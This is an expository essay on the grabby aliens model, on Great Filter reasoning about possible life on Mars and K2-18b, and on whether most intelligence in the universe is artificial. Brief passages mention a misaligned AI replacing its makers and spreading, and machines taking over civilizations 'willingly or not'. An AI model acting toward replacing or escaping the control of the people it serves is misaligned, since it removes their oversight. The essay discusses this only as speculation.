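The physicist S. Jay Olson had been modelling this kind of expansion for several years, beginning with *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). The share of space that is still empty in his model is e<sup>-x</sup>, the same factor as in his SIA calculation, where x is the average number of civilizations that would have reached any given place by now. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) sets out how to calculate x at time t in an expanding universe:

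$$x = \frac{4\pi}{3}\int_0^t f(b)\; r(b)^3\; db, \qquad r(b) = v\int_b^t \frac{du}{a(u)}$$

Here f(b) is the rate per unit of volume at which expanding civilizations appear at time b, and r(b) is how far a civilization born at time b has spread by time t. The speed at which it expands is v, and a is the factor by which the universe has stretched. If x is 0.6, e<sup>-0.6</sup>, or 55%, of space is still empty.

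Hanson and colleagues replaced Olson's fairly detailed version of f with a simple power law, which let them estimate everything in the model from three observations. They define a grabby civilization by four assumptions:

- It expands in every direction at a speed that is the same for all grabby civilizations.
- It clearly changes the look of the volume it holds.
- It appears at a random place outside the volumes of others, with a chance that rises as a power of time.
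- It never dies out or gives up space unless another grabby civilization displaces it.

In the model, quiet civilizations become grabby within 10 million years or not at all. Hanson and colleagues argue that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory whenever they could. They don't claim that most civilizations will expand, but they argue that even a rare exception would come to occupy far more space than all the civilizations that stayed at home. An expansion would also be hard to stop everywhere at once, because distant parts of the frontier could hardly coordinate.

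### Fitting three numbers

The chance that a grabby civilization has appeared in a given region by time t, if no other has taken the region first, is

$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

The model's three parameters are the power n, the timescale k and the expansion speed s.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the power from the history of life on Earth. Published estimates of the number of hard steps range from about 3 to 9. The power for a whole region of galaxies is usually somewhat higher than for one planet, so they use 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

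They estimate the timescale, k, from our date. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby soon and that nothing about our place and time is special. Today is then like a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations appear, and we are as likely to be at the 10th percentile as at the 50th or the 90th. This fixes k to within about a factor of two. They argue that we can use our date even if we never expand, just as a person on a strange planet who feels able to jump 1.3 meters can infer that gravity is weak there without jumping.

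The speed comes from the fact that we see no alien volumes in the sky.

To find out what these numbers imply, Hanson and colleagues scatter 100 million possible civilizations at random in a box and draw each one's starting time from the power law. Then, working from the earliest to the latest, they delete any that would start inside a volume an earlier one had already reached. Suppose frontiers move one unit of distance per unit of time and a civilization appears at time 2. A rival three units away survives if it would appear at time 4 but is deleted if it would appear at time 6, because the frontier gets there at time 5.

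The real universe expands while this goes on. The simulation accounts for that by measuring distances on a map that stretches along with the galaxies and using a clock on which light always covers the same map distance per tick. The probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would slow down on such a map as they coasted. Hanson and colleagues keep the frontier's speed constant because settlers stop, build and launch again from local material, regaining their speed relative to their surroundings.

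On this map, a slower expansion speed only packs the same pattern of civilizations closer together, and a different k only rescales time and distance. A few runs for each value of n therefore cover everything the model can produce.

### Why fast civilizations are hard to see

Suppose that a grabby civilization appears a billion light-years from a young planet, and ignore the stretching of space. Its light reaches the planet after a billion years. Its frontier takes longer, and during the gap anyone on the planet could see it coming. If d is the distance and c the speed of light, the gap lasts

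$$\frac{d}{s} - \frac{d}{c}$$

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Years between first light and arrival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion |
| 50% | 1 billion |
| 75% | 333 million |
| 90% | 111 million |
| 99% | 10 million |

Once a grabby civilization's frontier reaches a planet, no new civilization like ours can develop there. Observers like us can therefore see a grabby civilization only during the gap between the arrival of its light and the arrival of its frontier. When expansion is fast, this gap is so short that few observers live in it. If a grabby civilization were close enough for us to see, it would in most cases have reached us already, and we wouldn't exist.

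*Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) called the result an "extragalactic Fermi paradox", in which we see no civilizations beyond the Milky Way even though they already fill a substantial part of the universe.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light. In their simulations, a civilization that has just become grabby will probably see no others if the expansion speed is above about three-quarters of light speed. Speeds below a third of light speed fit our empty sky very badly. The volumes these civilizations control would be hard to overlook, because most would appear much larger than the full moon.

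We should expect an empty sky if grabby aliens expand fast, but also if there are none. In one of the paper's worked scenarios, where they expand at half the speed of light, more than three-quarters of new grabby civilizations can see another. Our empty sky therefore favors a universe with no grabby civilizations over that scenario by more than 4 to 1. The case that they exist has to come from our early date.

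It is also possible that grabby volumes look only slightly different from empty ones and that astronomers haven't noticed. An empty-looking sky would then put no limit on how fast grabby civilizations expand, and the model predicts that a careful search would find long circular borders across the sky. Ivliev argues that expansion need not be visible at all, in which case the model limits the number of expanding civilizations but not their appearance.

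### What the model predicts

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At today's density of galaxies, that many would fill a cube about 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years on a side. If our descendants expand too, the estimate is that they will meet another grabby civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

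The press release Grabby Aliens (2021) gives a rate of roughly one grabby civilization per million galaxies. Many of these galaxies are dwarfs, so the average one has about 100 million stars, a thousandth of the Milky Way's number. The rate is therefore roughly one per thousand galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or one per 10<sup>14</sup> stars.

The paper gives detailed figures for two scenarios. The ranges cover the middle half of the simulated cases:

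| | Power 6, half light speed | Power 12, three-quarters light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Date when grabby civilizations appear (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3–21.2 | 13.5–16.0 |
| Time until one meets another | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 million to 880 million years |
| Share of space already taken when it appears | 17–68% | 19–71% |

In the slower scenario, at least three-quarters of grabby civilizations appear more than a billion years from now. We would still be early, but much less early than in a universe without a deadline.

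By Olson's formula, 40–50% of space is taken when the average number of arrivals per place is between 0.5 and 0.7. Finnveden applied SIA to ranges for the Drake equation and got a median of 0.68. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both methods assume that expanding civilizations are numerous and then estimate how many can fit around a place that is still empty, a number that is bound to be near one.

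### Quiet civilizations and our own chances

The model does not directly describe quiet civilizations, but it relates their number to our prospects. Let R be the number of quiet civilizations for every grabby one. If we are typical, our chance of becoming grabby is about 1/R. A larger R means more quiet civilizations near us but a lower chance that we become grabby.

With a power of 6, Hanson and colleagues calculate how large R has to be before we should expect one quiet civilization in a given region:

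| Where and when | R must exceed | Our chance of becoming grabby is then below |
|---|---|---|
| Active somewhere we could now see it, in any galaxy | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ever in our galaxy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that quiet civilizations last a million years. If they last 100,000 years, R in those rows has to be ten times as high. All three rows assume that grabby civilizations expand at light speed, which spreads them as thinly as possible. If they expand at half light speed, the R needed for one quiet civilization ever in our galaxy falls by a factor of eight, to about 1,250, and the other two thresholds fall by a factor of four.

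One of the authors asked his Twitter followers about humanity's chances, and the median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5, or a 40% chance that we become grabby. If R is 2.5, the figures for light-speed expansion imply that the expected number of other civilizations that have ever existed in our galaxy is 2.5 ÷ 10,000, or 1/4,000. Anyone that optimistic about our future should expect radio searches of the Milky Way to find nothing.

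As with Olson and Ord's q, a low chance of becoming grabby might only mean that most civilizations choose not to expand. But Hanson and colleagues think that in many of the futures where we don't expand, we can't, because we have died out or come under some permanent limit. A low R also wouldn't guarantee that the original species does well, since a misaligned AI that replaced its makers and spread would count as grabby.

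### Whether small stars can host civilizations

Planets around the small red stars that live for trillions of years may be bad places for life. A planet has to orbit very close to such a star to stay warm, so one side may always face the star, and flares could strip away its atmosphere. If hardly any of these planets are habitable, we are not especially early and don't need a deadline to explain our date.

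Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection works only if small stars are almost completely lifeless. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about a thousand times as long, so with two hard steps, each of its planets has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Even if only one in a thousand of those planets were habitable, they would produce a thousand times as many civilizations as the same number of planets around stars like the Sun. Hanson and colleagues find it hard to believe that small stars are so lifeless, because the listed problems mostly concern Earth-like planets. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where flares and a permanent night side would matter much less.

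A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, points out a handicap that would do more damage. It quotes a formula of Hanson's own in which the chance of completing N hard steps depends on the volume V where life can exist and its metabolism M per unit of volume, as well as on the time available, W. Leaving out delays, the chance is proportional to

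$$(V \times M \times W)^N$$

If a planet has a thousand times as long for life to evolve but only a thousandth as much biological activity, the two effects cancel out, however many steps evolution requires. Nobody knows whether planets of small stars are that unproductive, and a thousandfold deficit seems unlikely on a planet with liquid water. A smaller deficit would still reduce the advantage of the extra time at every step.

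The other premise is that evolution had to pass through hard steps. In 2021, Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of this premise, but Mills and colleagues have since published one. If evolution needs only a few billion years on any suitable planet, a planet with a trillion-year lifetime has no great advantage over shorter-lived ones, and most civilizations should appear a few billion years after their stars form. Humans arrived well after star formation peaked, so on that view our date is unremarkable.

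### Cook's replication

Even if both premises hold, inferring from our early date that aliens exist requires treating ourselves as a random draw from all civilizations. This is a form of SSA, and Cook found that it doesn't support the conclusion Hanson and colleagues drew.

Cook's model has eight parameters, which include the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest habitable lifetime, the speed of expansion and the fraction of civilizations that become grabby. Instead of choosing one value for each, Cook gave each a range and updated on our date, the Earth's habitable lifetime and the empty sky. The calculation used three sets of starting beliefs, from "bullish", with few hard steps and many civilizations, to "bearish". The table shows the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe:

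| Starting beliefs | SIA | SSA, counting only observers in civilizations that haven't expanded | SSA, counting all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Balanced | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Bearish | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The middle SSA column is based on what Cook takes to be the same class of observers that Hanson and colleagues used, but its results support the opposite conclusion. Under the bullish beliefs, the evidence raises the chance that we are alone from 20% to 64%.

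The results differ because Cook let the longest habitable lifetime of planets vary, and short lifetimes explain our early date better than a deadline does. In one comparison, there are seven hard steps that take about a trillion years each. If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, about 5,200 grabby civilizations exist by 20 billion years after the Big Bang, enough to impose a deadline. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, the expected number is 0.4, too few to impose one. Yet our situation is about 10,000 times as probable in the second case.

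A deadline rules out civilizations that would arise in the distant future, but not those on planets older than the Earth. If space fills up 20 billion years after the Big Bang, a planet that has been habitable since year 5 billion has 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as the Earth has had. With seven hard steps, it is 3<sup>7</sup>, or about 2,200, times as likely to produce one. Most civilizations should then live on old planets around long-lived stars, but we don't. Hanson and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Sun's age.

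Cook also objects that they reason from two different classes of observers. They treat us as typical of civilizations on planets with about the Earth's lifetime when they estimate the number of hard steps, but as typical of civilizations on all planets when they argue that we are early. If they used only the narrower class, we would not be very early, because star formation comes to an end and all members of that class would appear within about the next 50 billion years. If they used only the wider class, our date would be evidence against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived planets that creates the puzzle.

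After Hanson replied, Cook conceded that biology gives other reasons to expect more than three hard steps, since one can judge how difficult each transition looks without using dates. That answers the objection to the choice of n, but it doesn't restore the case for a deadline, because the comparison above already assumed seven hard steps.

The replication doesn't rule out grabby aliens. On Cook's SSA calculation, someone who is certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life should still expect to have grabby neighbors eventually. Under SIA we should expect them whether or not those planets are habitable, though perhaps fewer than Hanson and colleagues estimate. In the world that best predicts our observations in Cook's model, about 7,000 grabby civilizations have appeared or will appear in a volume the size of the observable universe. Hanson and colleagues' rate of one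 per million galaxies would give about 850,000 in the same volume. Planets of red dwarfs are uninhabitable in Cook's world, so the best case for grabby aliens is one in which our date is hardly early and the deadline they set explains little.

### Observers inside a grabby volume

In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) uses the reasoning behind the argument from earliness to challenge its conclusion. Hanson and colleagues reason that if red dwarfs produced most observers, we would probably find ourselves near a red dwarf. But a grabby civilization that fills a million galaxies should contain vastly more observers than any single planet, so by the same reasoning we would probably find ourselves inside such a civilization.

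The paper avoids this by counting only the places where civilizations originate. Barta thinks this is arbitrary, because if we may leave out the residents of grabby volumes on the grounds that we know we aren't among them, we may also leave out everyone near a red dwarf, which leaves no earliness to explain. The objection is fair, since SSA has no rule for choosing the reference class. A defender could say that the model is about when civilizations begin, so it is natural to count beginnings. That makes the choice reasonable but not compulsory, and the evidence for grabby aliens shouldn't depend on it.

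Barta considers several ways to keep both grabby aliens and a reference class that includes everyone, but finds none of them appealing. Automated probes might do the expanding while the population stays at home, but even a tiny population per star would outnumber us across millions of galaxies. The expanding civilizations might be unconscious machines, which wouldn't count as observers. Or a physical catastrophe, such as a collapse of the vacuum, might be spreading instead and destroying everything it reaches.

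In Cook's last column, including everyone inside grabby volumes in the reference class raises the probability that we are alone only from 85% to 89% on the balanced beliefs, because the narrower class had already lowered the probability of grabby aliens. Cook doesn't put much weight on the higher figure because grabby civilizations might simulate people in our situation, in which case some observers inside a grabby volume would see the same empty sky that we do.

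## What finding alien life would tell us about our future

Most of the evidence about the steps behind us comes from Earth, where any observer was bound to find that every step had succeeded. Life on another planet would be better evidence, because our existence doesn't depend on it. In *Where Are They*, written in 2008 while NASA was preparing its next Mars rover, Bostrom argued that such a discovery would be bad news for humanity. He hoped the rover would find only dead rocks.

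### Why Bostrom wants Mars to be dead

Bostrom reasons that if life began independently on two planets of the same star, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could then hardly be the Great Filter. The filter would have to be at some other step, possibly one still ahead of us.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is sure there is one main filter, and that a second origin of life in the solar system is a thousand times less likely if the origin of life is that filter:

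| Where the filter lies | Before the find | Relative chance of the find | After the find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 60% | 1 | 0.15% |
| Later evolution | 25% | 1,000 | 62% |
| Ahead of us | 15% | 1,000 | 37% |

The exact factor matters little. A factor of a million would also give about 37%, because a factor of a thousand already rules out the origin of life as the filter almost completely. How the other 40% is divided between later evolution and a filter ahead matters much more. The discovery doesn't change the odds between those two, just as life's early start on Earth doesn't, so someone convinced that complex cells were very unlikely to evolve could take the news calmly.

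Finding no life on Mars would be good news, but it would change the estimate less than finding life would. If an easy origin gave life a 50% chance of starting on Mars, finding none would cut the 15% to about 9%. If the chance were only 10%, the figure would fall to 14%.

Finding a second origin of life would also bring back the paradox that *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* tried to remove, because that paper's argument depends mainly on uncertainty about how likely life is to begin.

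Bostrom still did not oppose Mars missions. He thought we might as well know about the danger, since finding life there would reveal it without increasing it.

### From microbes to altered galaxies

Bostrom considered fossils of complex life worse news than microbes, and said that a vertebrate-like skeleton would be the worst news ever to appear on a newspaper cover. To put numbers on his ranking and extend it, suppose that the 25% for later evolution consists of 15% for the steps up to complex animals and 10% for those from animals to technology. Each find again counts a thousand to one against a filter at any step it shows to be easy:

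| Find | Chance that the filter is ahead |
|---|---|
| Microbes of separate origin | 37% |
| Microbes related to ours | about 15%, as before |
| Complex animals of separate origin | 60% |
| Ruins of a civilization | 99% |
| A living civilization that hasn't expanded | 99% |
| A visibly altered galaxy | 15%, but the filter is much weaker |

Finding microbes on Mars that are related to life on Earth would hardly change the estimated chance of a filter ahead, because life would have begun only once and then travelled between the planets on a rock. If those microbes had evolved into animals separately on Mars, the origin of life could still be the filter, so the chance of a filter ahead would rise only to about 18%.

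Finding a living alien civilization or the ruins of one would show that every step up to our stage is fairly easy, provided that the civilization arose independently of ours. Its distance from us would matter too. If there were one such civilization per large galaxy, Hanson's reasoning implies that the chance of getting from our stage to a visible expansion is at most about one in 10 billion.

Alien ruins sound more ominous than a radio signal, and they might show what killed their builders. A signal from a civilization much older than ours would show that a civilization can survive for a long time without expanding. But it would be poor evidence of how long civilizations typically last. If half of all civilizations broadcast for a century and half for a million years, 99.99% of those broadcasting at any moment would be long-lived.

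An altered galaxy would be the best news on the list, because somebody would have completed every step. If one of the 100,000 galaxies in the infrared survey by Griffith and colleagues had turned out to be artificial, that would suggest roughly one expanding civilization per 10<sup>16</sup> stars. The whole filter would then be about 100,000 times weaker than Hanson supposed. Any step could account for the difference, including those ahead of us. (We might still not know whether the civilization's founders had survived its expansion.)

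### When the argument fails

The example assumes that there is a single filter and that easy past steps say nothing about future ones. Verendel and Häggström (2017), in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, dropped the first assumption and tested the second. They use three unknown probabilities:

- r is the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life.
- s is the chance that simple life then leads to a civilization at our stage.
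- q is the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe.

With N planets, the chance of an empty sky is

$$(1 - rsq)^N$$

Finding microbes on one planet multiplies the weight of each combination of r, s and q by r. Finding a civilization at our stage multiplies it by rs. Verendel and Häggström compared three priors and asked how each discovery changes the average value of q. The table applies their model to 10<sup>22</sup> planets, the number they suggest, and its last row adds a fourth prior for comparison:

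| Prior | Average q after the empty sky | After microbes as well | After a civilization instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all three independent | 3.8% | 2.0% | 10<sup>-19</sup> |
| Log-uniform down to 10<sup>-100</sup>, all three independent | 0.42% | 0.35% | 7 × 10<sup>-22</sup> |
| Log-uniform, r = s = q | 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
| Log-uniform, r = s, q independent | 0.39% | 10<sup>-13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-23</sup> |

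The uniform prior supports Bostrom's argument, but it implies a probability of only 10<sup>-50</sup> that r is below 10<sup>-50</sup>. Verendel and Häggström consider that probability far too low for the origin of life.

With independent log-uniform priors, finding microbes would be only slightly bad news for our future. The prior allows s, the probability that microbial life leads to a civilization at our stage, to be as low as 10<sup>-100</sup>. So even if life starts everywhere, a strong filter could still lie between microbes and us. Only finding a civilization at our stage would rule out such a filter.

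The argument fails under a prior that makes all three probabilities equal. Verendel and Häggström justify this prior by suggesting that some universes may be generally good at producing complexity and others generally bad at it. Finding microbes would then suggest that we live in a good one, and would raise the average q a hundredfold. The average would still be tiny, because the sky is empty only if the product of the three probabilities is no more than about 10<sup>-22</sup>, so none of them can be much above one in 20 million. They consider perfect correlation too extreme to be a very good choice, but they prove that finding microbes still raises the average q if a small share of the uniform prior is mixed in.

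A correlation between r and s is easier to believe than one that also includes q. Chemistry that readily produces cells might well produce complex cells too, but it is hard to see why it would help a civilization survive its own weapons. The last row assumes that the correlation stops at our stage. In that case, finding microbes would show that every step up to civilization is easy, so only the steps ahead of us could explain the empty sky, and the discovery would be far worse news than Bostrom feared. Correlation makes the news less bad only if it extends to those later steps.

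### If SIA is right

Verendel and Häggström follow Bostrom in not counting our own existence as evidence, but they acknowledge that this depends on the choice between SSA and SIA. Under SIA, our existence would carry the weight rs, the same as the discovery of another civilization at our stage. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore already believe the figures in the last column, and finding microbes should make them only slightly more pessimistic about our future.

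The same thing happens in the simpler example. If a filter ahead of us means a million times as many civilizations at our stage, SIA raises the probability of such a filter from 15% to 99.9994% before anyone has looked for life on Mars. Finding microbes there that arose independently of life on Earth would then raise it to 99.9998%.

Finding alien life would matter much more to someone who has doubts about SIA. If they had 10% confidence in SIA and 90% in a version of SSA that counts only people at our stage, the discovery would raise their probability of a filter ahead, averaged across the two assumptions, from about 24% to 44%.

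### The spotted rock in Jezero crater

The best candidate for evidence of life on Mars is a mudstone called Cheyava Falls, which NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in July 2024. The rock lies in an old river channel that fed a lake in Jezero crater more than 3 billion years ago. Joel Hurowitz of Stony Brook University and colleagues described it in *Nature* in September 2025, and NASA announced that it contains a "potential biosignature", a feature that may have a biological origin.

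The Bulgarian newspaper Trud explains in *НАСА обявява невероятно откритие, което може би е разрешило дебата* that the rover's instruments mapped organic carbon together with iron, phosphate and sulfur. The rock also has "leopard spots" with rims rich in vivianite, an iron phosphate, and centers rich in greigite, an iron sulfide. On Earth, both minerals often form where microbes in oxygen-poor mud get their energy from iron or sulfate. The textures suggest that the reactions took place at temperatures life could tolerate. Hurowitz and colleagues stress that some unknown chemistry that doesn't involve life could also explain the spots.

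A follow-up study in *Science Advances* confirmed the organic carbon. According to SciTechDaily's *Perseverance Finds Organic Carbon Preserved Just Beneath the Martian Surface*, it consists of large, tangled networks of carbon atoms. Such networks also occur in meteorites and can form with or without life.

Only laboratories on Earth have the equipment to take the question much further, and as of October 2026 the sample was still in a sealed tube on Mars. The Romanian channel Antena 3 reports in *NASA crede că are deja o dovadă cu bioamprentă* that NASA gave up its original plan to fetch the samples after the estimated cost reached about $11 billion and the return date slipped to 2040. NASA says it still intends to collect them, but has no concrete plan. China hopes to launch its Tianwen-3 mission in 2028 and bring back other Martian samples around 2031.

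To use the spots in a calculation like Bostrom's, we would need to know how often lifeless mud produces them, which nobody knows. Even proof that microbes made them might not show that life began separately on Mars. Meteorites from Mars have landed on Earth, so Martian microbes could be our relatives, and a mineral stain contains no genetic code to compare with ours. With the invented numbers, proof of life without proof of a separate origin would put the chance of a filter ahead between 15% and 37%.

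### The disputed gas on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet 124 light-years away with about 2.6 times the Earth's radius and 8.6 times its mass. When it passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, and each gas absorbs its own set of wavelengths. Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues observed one such transit in the mid-infrared with the James Webb Space Telescope. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), they reported dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a related gas called DMDS, or both, at three-sigma significance, well below the five sigma physicists usually require. On Earth, these gases come mainly from marine life.

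*Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues, 2025) combined this transit with two earlier ones observed in the near-infrared. In the original team's version of the data, adding the two gases made the model slightly less probable. In two new versions, the odds in favor of the gases were about 10 to 1 and 16 to 1, far short of the 150 to 1 that Luque and colleagues treat as the standard for a detection. Ethane, which forms from methane without life, fit the data equally well. Luis Welbanks of Arizona State University and colleagues tried more than 90 alternatives to DMS, and according to Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated*, almost all fit the data as well or better.

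*A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026), from the group that made the original claim, found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two similar planets, but not on the other seven, which are too hot or too large for life. An instrument fault should have affected all ten, so this is a reasonable argument that the signal is real. The survey doesn't identify the gas, because ten different molecules pass its threshold in the two versions of the K2-18b data from the original claim, and chloroethane fits better than DMS.

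It's also unclear whether K2-18b has an ocean for anything to live in. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) argues that it does, but *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) finds no strong evidence for a water-rich interior and can explain the observations without DMS.

More data will arrive slowly. Luque and colleagues estimate that just showing at three sigma that the spectrum isn't flat would take 26 more mid-infrared transits, give or take 13, and the telescope can observe only about four a year. Only one of the ten planets in the survey by Binet and colleagues has another mid-infrared transit scheduled, and it isn't K2-18b.

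The signal can't yet change estimates of the filter much, because the gas may not be there, and if it is, it may not come from life. Madhusudhan and colleagues themselves call for more work on how the gas could form without life. But confirmed life on K2-18b would be stronger evidence about the filter than confirmed life on Mars, because microbes 124 light-years away are very unlikely to be related to us.

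## Whether most intelligence in the universe is artificial

The searches on Mars and K2-18b are for biological life. Searches for civilizations have mostly assumed biology too, since they concentrate on stars whose planets could support something like us. Some astronomers and philosophers think this is a mistake. They argue that a species that can build radio transmitters will soon build machines more intelligent than itself, and that these machines should outlast their makers by so long that most intelligence in the universe is now artificial.

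### Dick's postbiological universe

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of science Steven Dick called a universe "postbiological" if most of its intelligent life is no longer biological. Such a universe can still contain plenty of animals and some species like ours.

Dick first estimates the likely age of other civilizations. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes 5 billion years to evolve, about as long as it took on Earth, the first civilizations could be 7.5 billion years old, or 4 to 5 billion in our galaxy. He then argues that a civilization could survive that long. An asteroid strike big enough to bring down a civilization may come every 300,000 years, but a society with self-sufficient settlements in space would survive one.

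Over such times, Dick expects culture to change a species far more than biology does. The human brain has kept the same capacity for 100,000 years, while technology has changed almost everything about how we live. His "intelligence principle" holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Societies that improve their intelligence gain an advantage over those that don't, and he considers AI the most promising way to do so.

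He expects a civilization to stay biological for about a century after it invents computers, then pass through a stage of human-machine hybrids, and almost certainly be postbiological after 1,000 years. If civilizations last a billion years and are biological for only a thousand of them, one in a million is biological at any given time.

### Shostak, Rees and Schneider

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, bases his version on human history. Radio dates from about 1900 and the computer from 1945, and Gizmodo quotes his estimate that AI probably follows computers by 50 to 100 years. Wall's *Electronic E.T.* (2016) describes a talk in which he compared merging people and machines to putting an engine in a horse. The engine makes the horse faster, but eventually someone builds a Maserati instead.

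In an article for The Conversation, the astronomer Martin Rees also expects a hybrid stage. He adds that the word "civilization" may be misleading, because what follows this stage could be a single integrated mind. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2016), the philosopher Susan Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the term also covers a brain that became superintelligent through biological enhancement.

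| | Time until machines overtake their makers | What happens to the makers | Whether the machines are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | Up to about 1,000 years after computers | They merge with machines, then give way to them | Not discussed |
| Shostak | At most a few centuries after radio | They merge with machines, then drop the biological part | Speaks of sentience passing to machines |
| Rees | One or two centuries from now | They may become cyborgs first | Takes no position |
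| Schneider | A few hundred years | They may be replaced or enhance themselves | Doubtful |

Schneider has leaned both for and against the idea that superintelligent aliens would be conscious. In *Alien Minds*, she judged that they probably would be. According to the blog Conscious Entities, she expected many of them to descend from reverse-engineered brains.

Her 2016 essay is more pessimistic. Silicon may be unable to support consciousness, just as it seems less suited than carbon to supporting life. Engineers may also avoid building conscious machines, because using them as workers could amount to slavery. People need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, and an experienced driver can do without it on a familiar road, so a machine that has mastered everything might not need it.

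Schneider suggests a test. If surgeons replace a part of the brain involved in consciousness with a silicon chip, and the patient loses some kind of experience, that chip is probably not enough for consciousness. A patient's report that nothing has changed is weaker evidence that the chip does support consciousness, because a chip that perfectly copied the behavior of the old neurons would produce the same report whether or not it was true.

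The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober give a reason to think that consciousness isn't limited to bodies like ours. They start from the Copernican principle that we are more likely to be ordinary than exceptional (Nautilus, *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, 2026). By that principle, it would be a remarkable coincidence if only the materials found in Earth's animals could support experience. But the argument doesn't show whether silicon can support it too.

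### Testing the premises

The shared argument needs four premises:

1. There are other technological civilizations, and most of them are much older than ours.
2. A civilization that invents radio can soon build machines more intelligent than itself.
3. At least some civilizations do so and let the machines take over, willingly or not.
4. The machines last far longer than their makers did.

The weakest part of the first premise is the assumption that other civilizations exist. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's ranges give a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, its only technological civilization is still run by biological minds. Dick accepts that his argument is about what intelligence becomes if it arises elsewhere.

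If other civilizations exist, most should be old. If the number of civilizations that have ever appeared grows as the sixth power of time, the middle value that Hanson and colleagues use, then half of them appeared more than 1.5 billion years ago, and fewer than one in a million appeared within the last thousand years.

The short interval between radio and AI, which Schneider calls the "short window observation" according to Motherboard, rests on the single case of humans, and machines haven't yet replaced us. There is some reason to expect other species to move quickly from radio to computers. Early computers used the same vacuum tubes as radios, so a species with one technology has most of what it needs for the other. Nothing comparable links computers to machines that can run a civilization. Programs have beaten the world's best chess and Go players, which disproves, for particular skills,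 an objection mentioned in Smithsonian Magazine that machines can become only as smart as their designers.

Fortunately for the hypothesis, the interval need not be short. If civilizations appear at a steady rate, the number of machine civilizations for every biological one is about

$$s \times \frac{L_m}{L_b}$$

where s is the fraction of civilizations that machines take over, L<sub>m</sub> is how long the machines last, and L<sub>b</sub> is how long the biological stage lasts. With Dick's billion years and thousand years, machines are in the majority as long as s is above one in a million. If the biological stage lasted a million years instead, s would need to be above only one in a thousand. Shostak can therefore say that it doesn't matter whether AI arrives in 2045 or 2250.

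For the same reason, the argument can hold even if there is considerable doubt about the intelligence principle. Dick admits that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution to derive it from. The pressure to improve also depends on having rivals, so a united planet might ban superhuman AI and keep the ban. In 1966, the engineers Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway thought that a society could avoid domination by its machines only by keeping them less intelligent than itself and regularly destroying them or clearing their memories. Even if 99% of civilizations managed this forever, machines could still be in the majority.

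The argument depends much more on how long machines last. Dick points out that machines can replace their parts, tolerate vacuum and radiation, and pass everything they know to the next generation. These advantages protect them from aging, but not from wars among themselves or from losing interest in continuing. No machine society has been observed, so a lifetime of a billion years is a guess. If machines typically lasted no longer than their makers, they would at most equal them in number, and only if they took over every civilization.

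The fact that we are biological may count against the hypothesis, by the same reasoning Barta used against grabby aliens. If machine minds would outnumber biological ones by a million to one, then under SSA applied to all minds, this fact favors a universe without machine minds by about a million to one. This evidence disappears if the machines are unconscious or if the reference class contains only biological minds. It also disappears under SIA, because adding machines to a universe doesn't reduce the number of observers in our situation.

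### Hot stars or the cold edge of the galaxy

Machines don't need water or a mild climate, so Shostak warns in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009) that astronomers who search habitable planets may be chasing "a very short-lived prey". He would spend some search time on places rich in energy and matter. *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (2010) reports that he suggested young, hot stars and the neighborhoods of galactic centers. He has also proposed watching the lines between two such places, in case machines there are signaling to each other.

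*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), by Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, recommends nearly the opposite. They adopt Dick's intelligence principle and conclude that advanced civilizations will care most about computing efficiently. The largest number of bits that a computer at temperature T can process with an amount of energy E is

$$I_{max} = \frac{E}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

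where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule, and at 3 kelvin to a hundred times as many.

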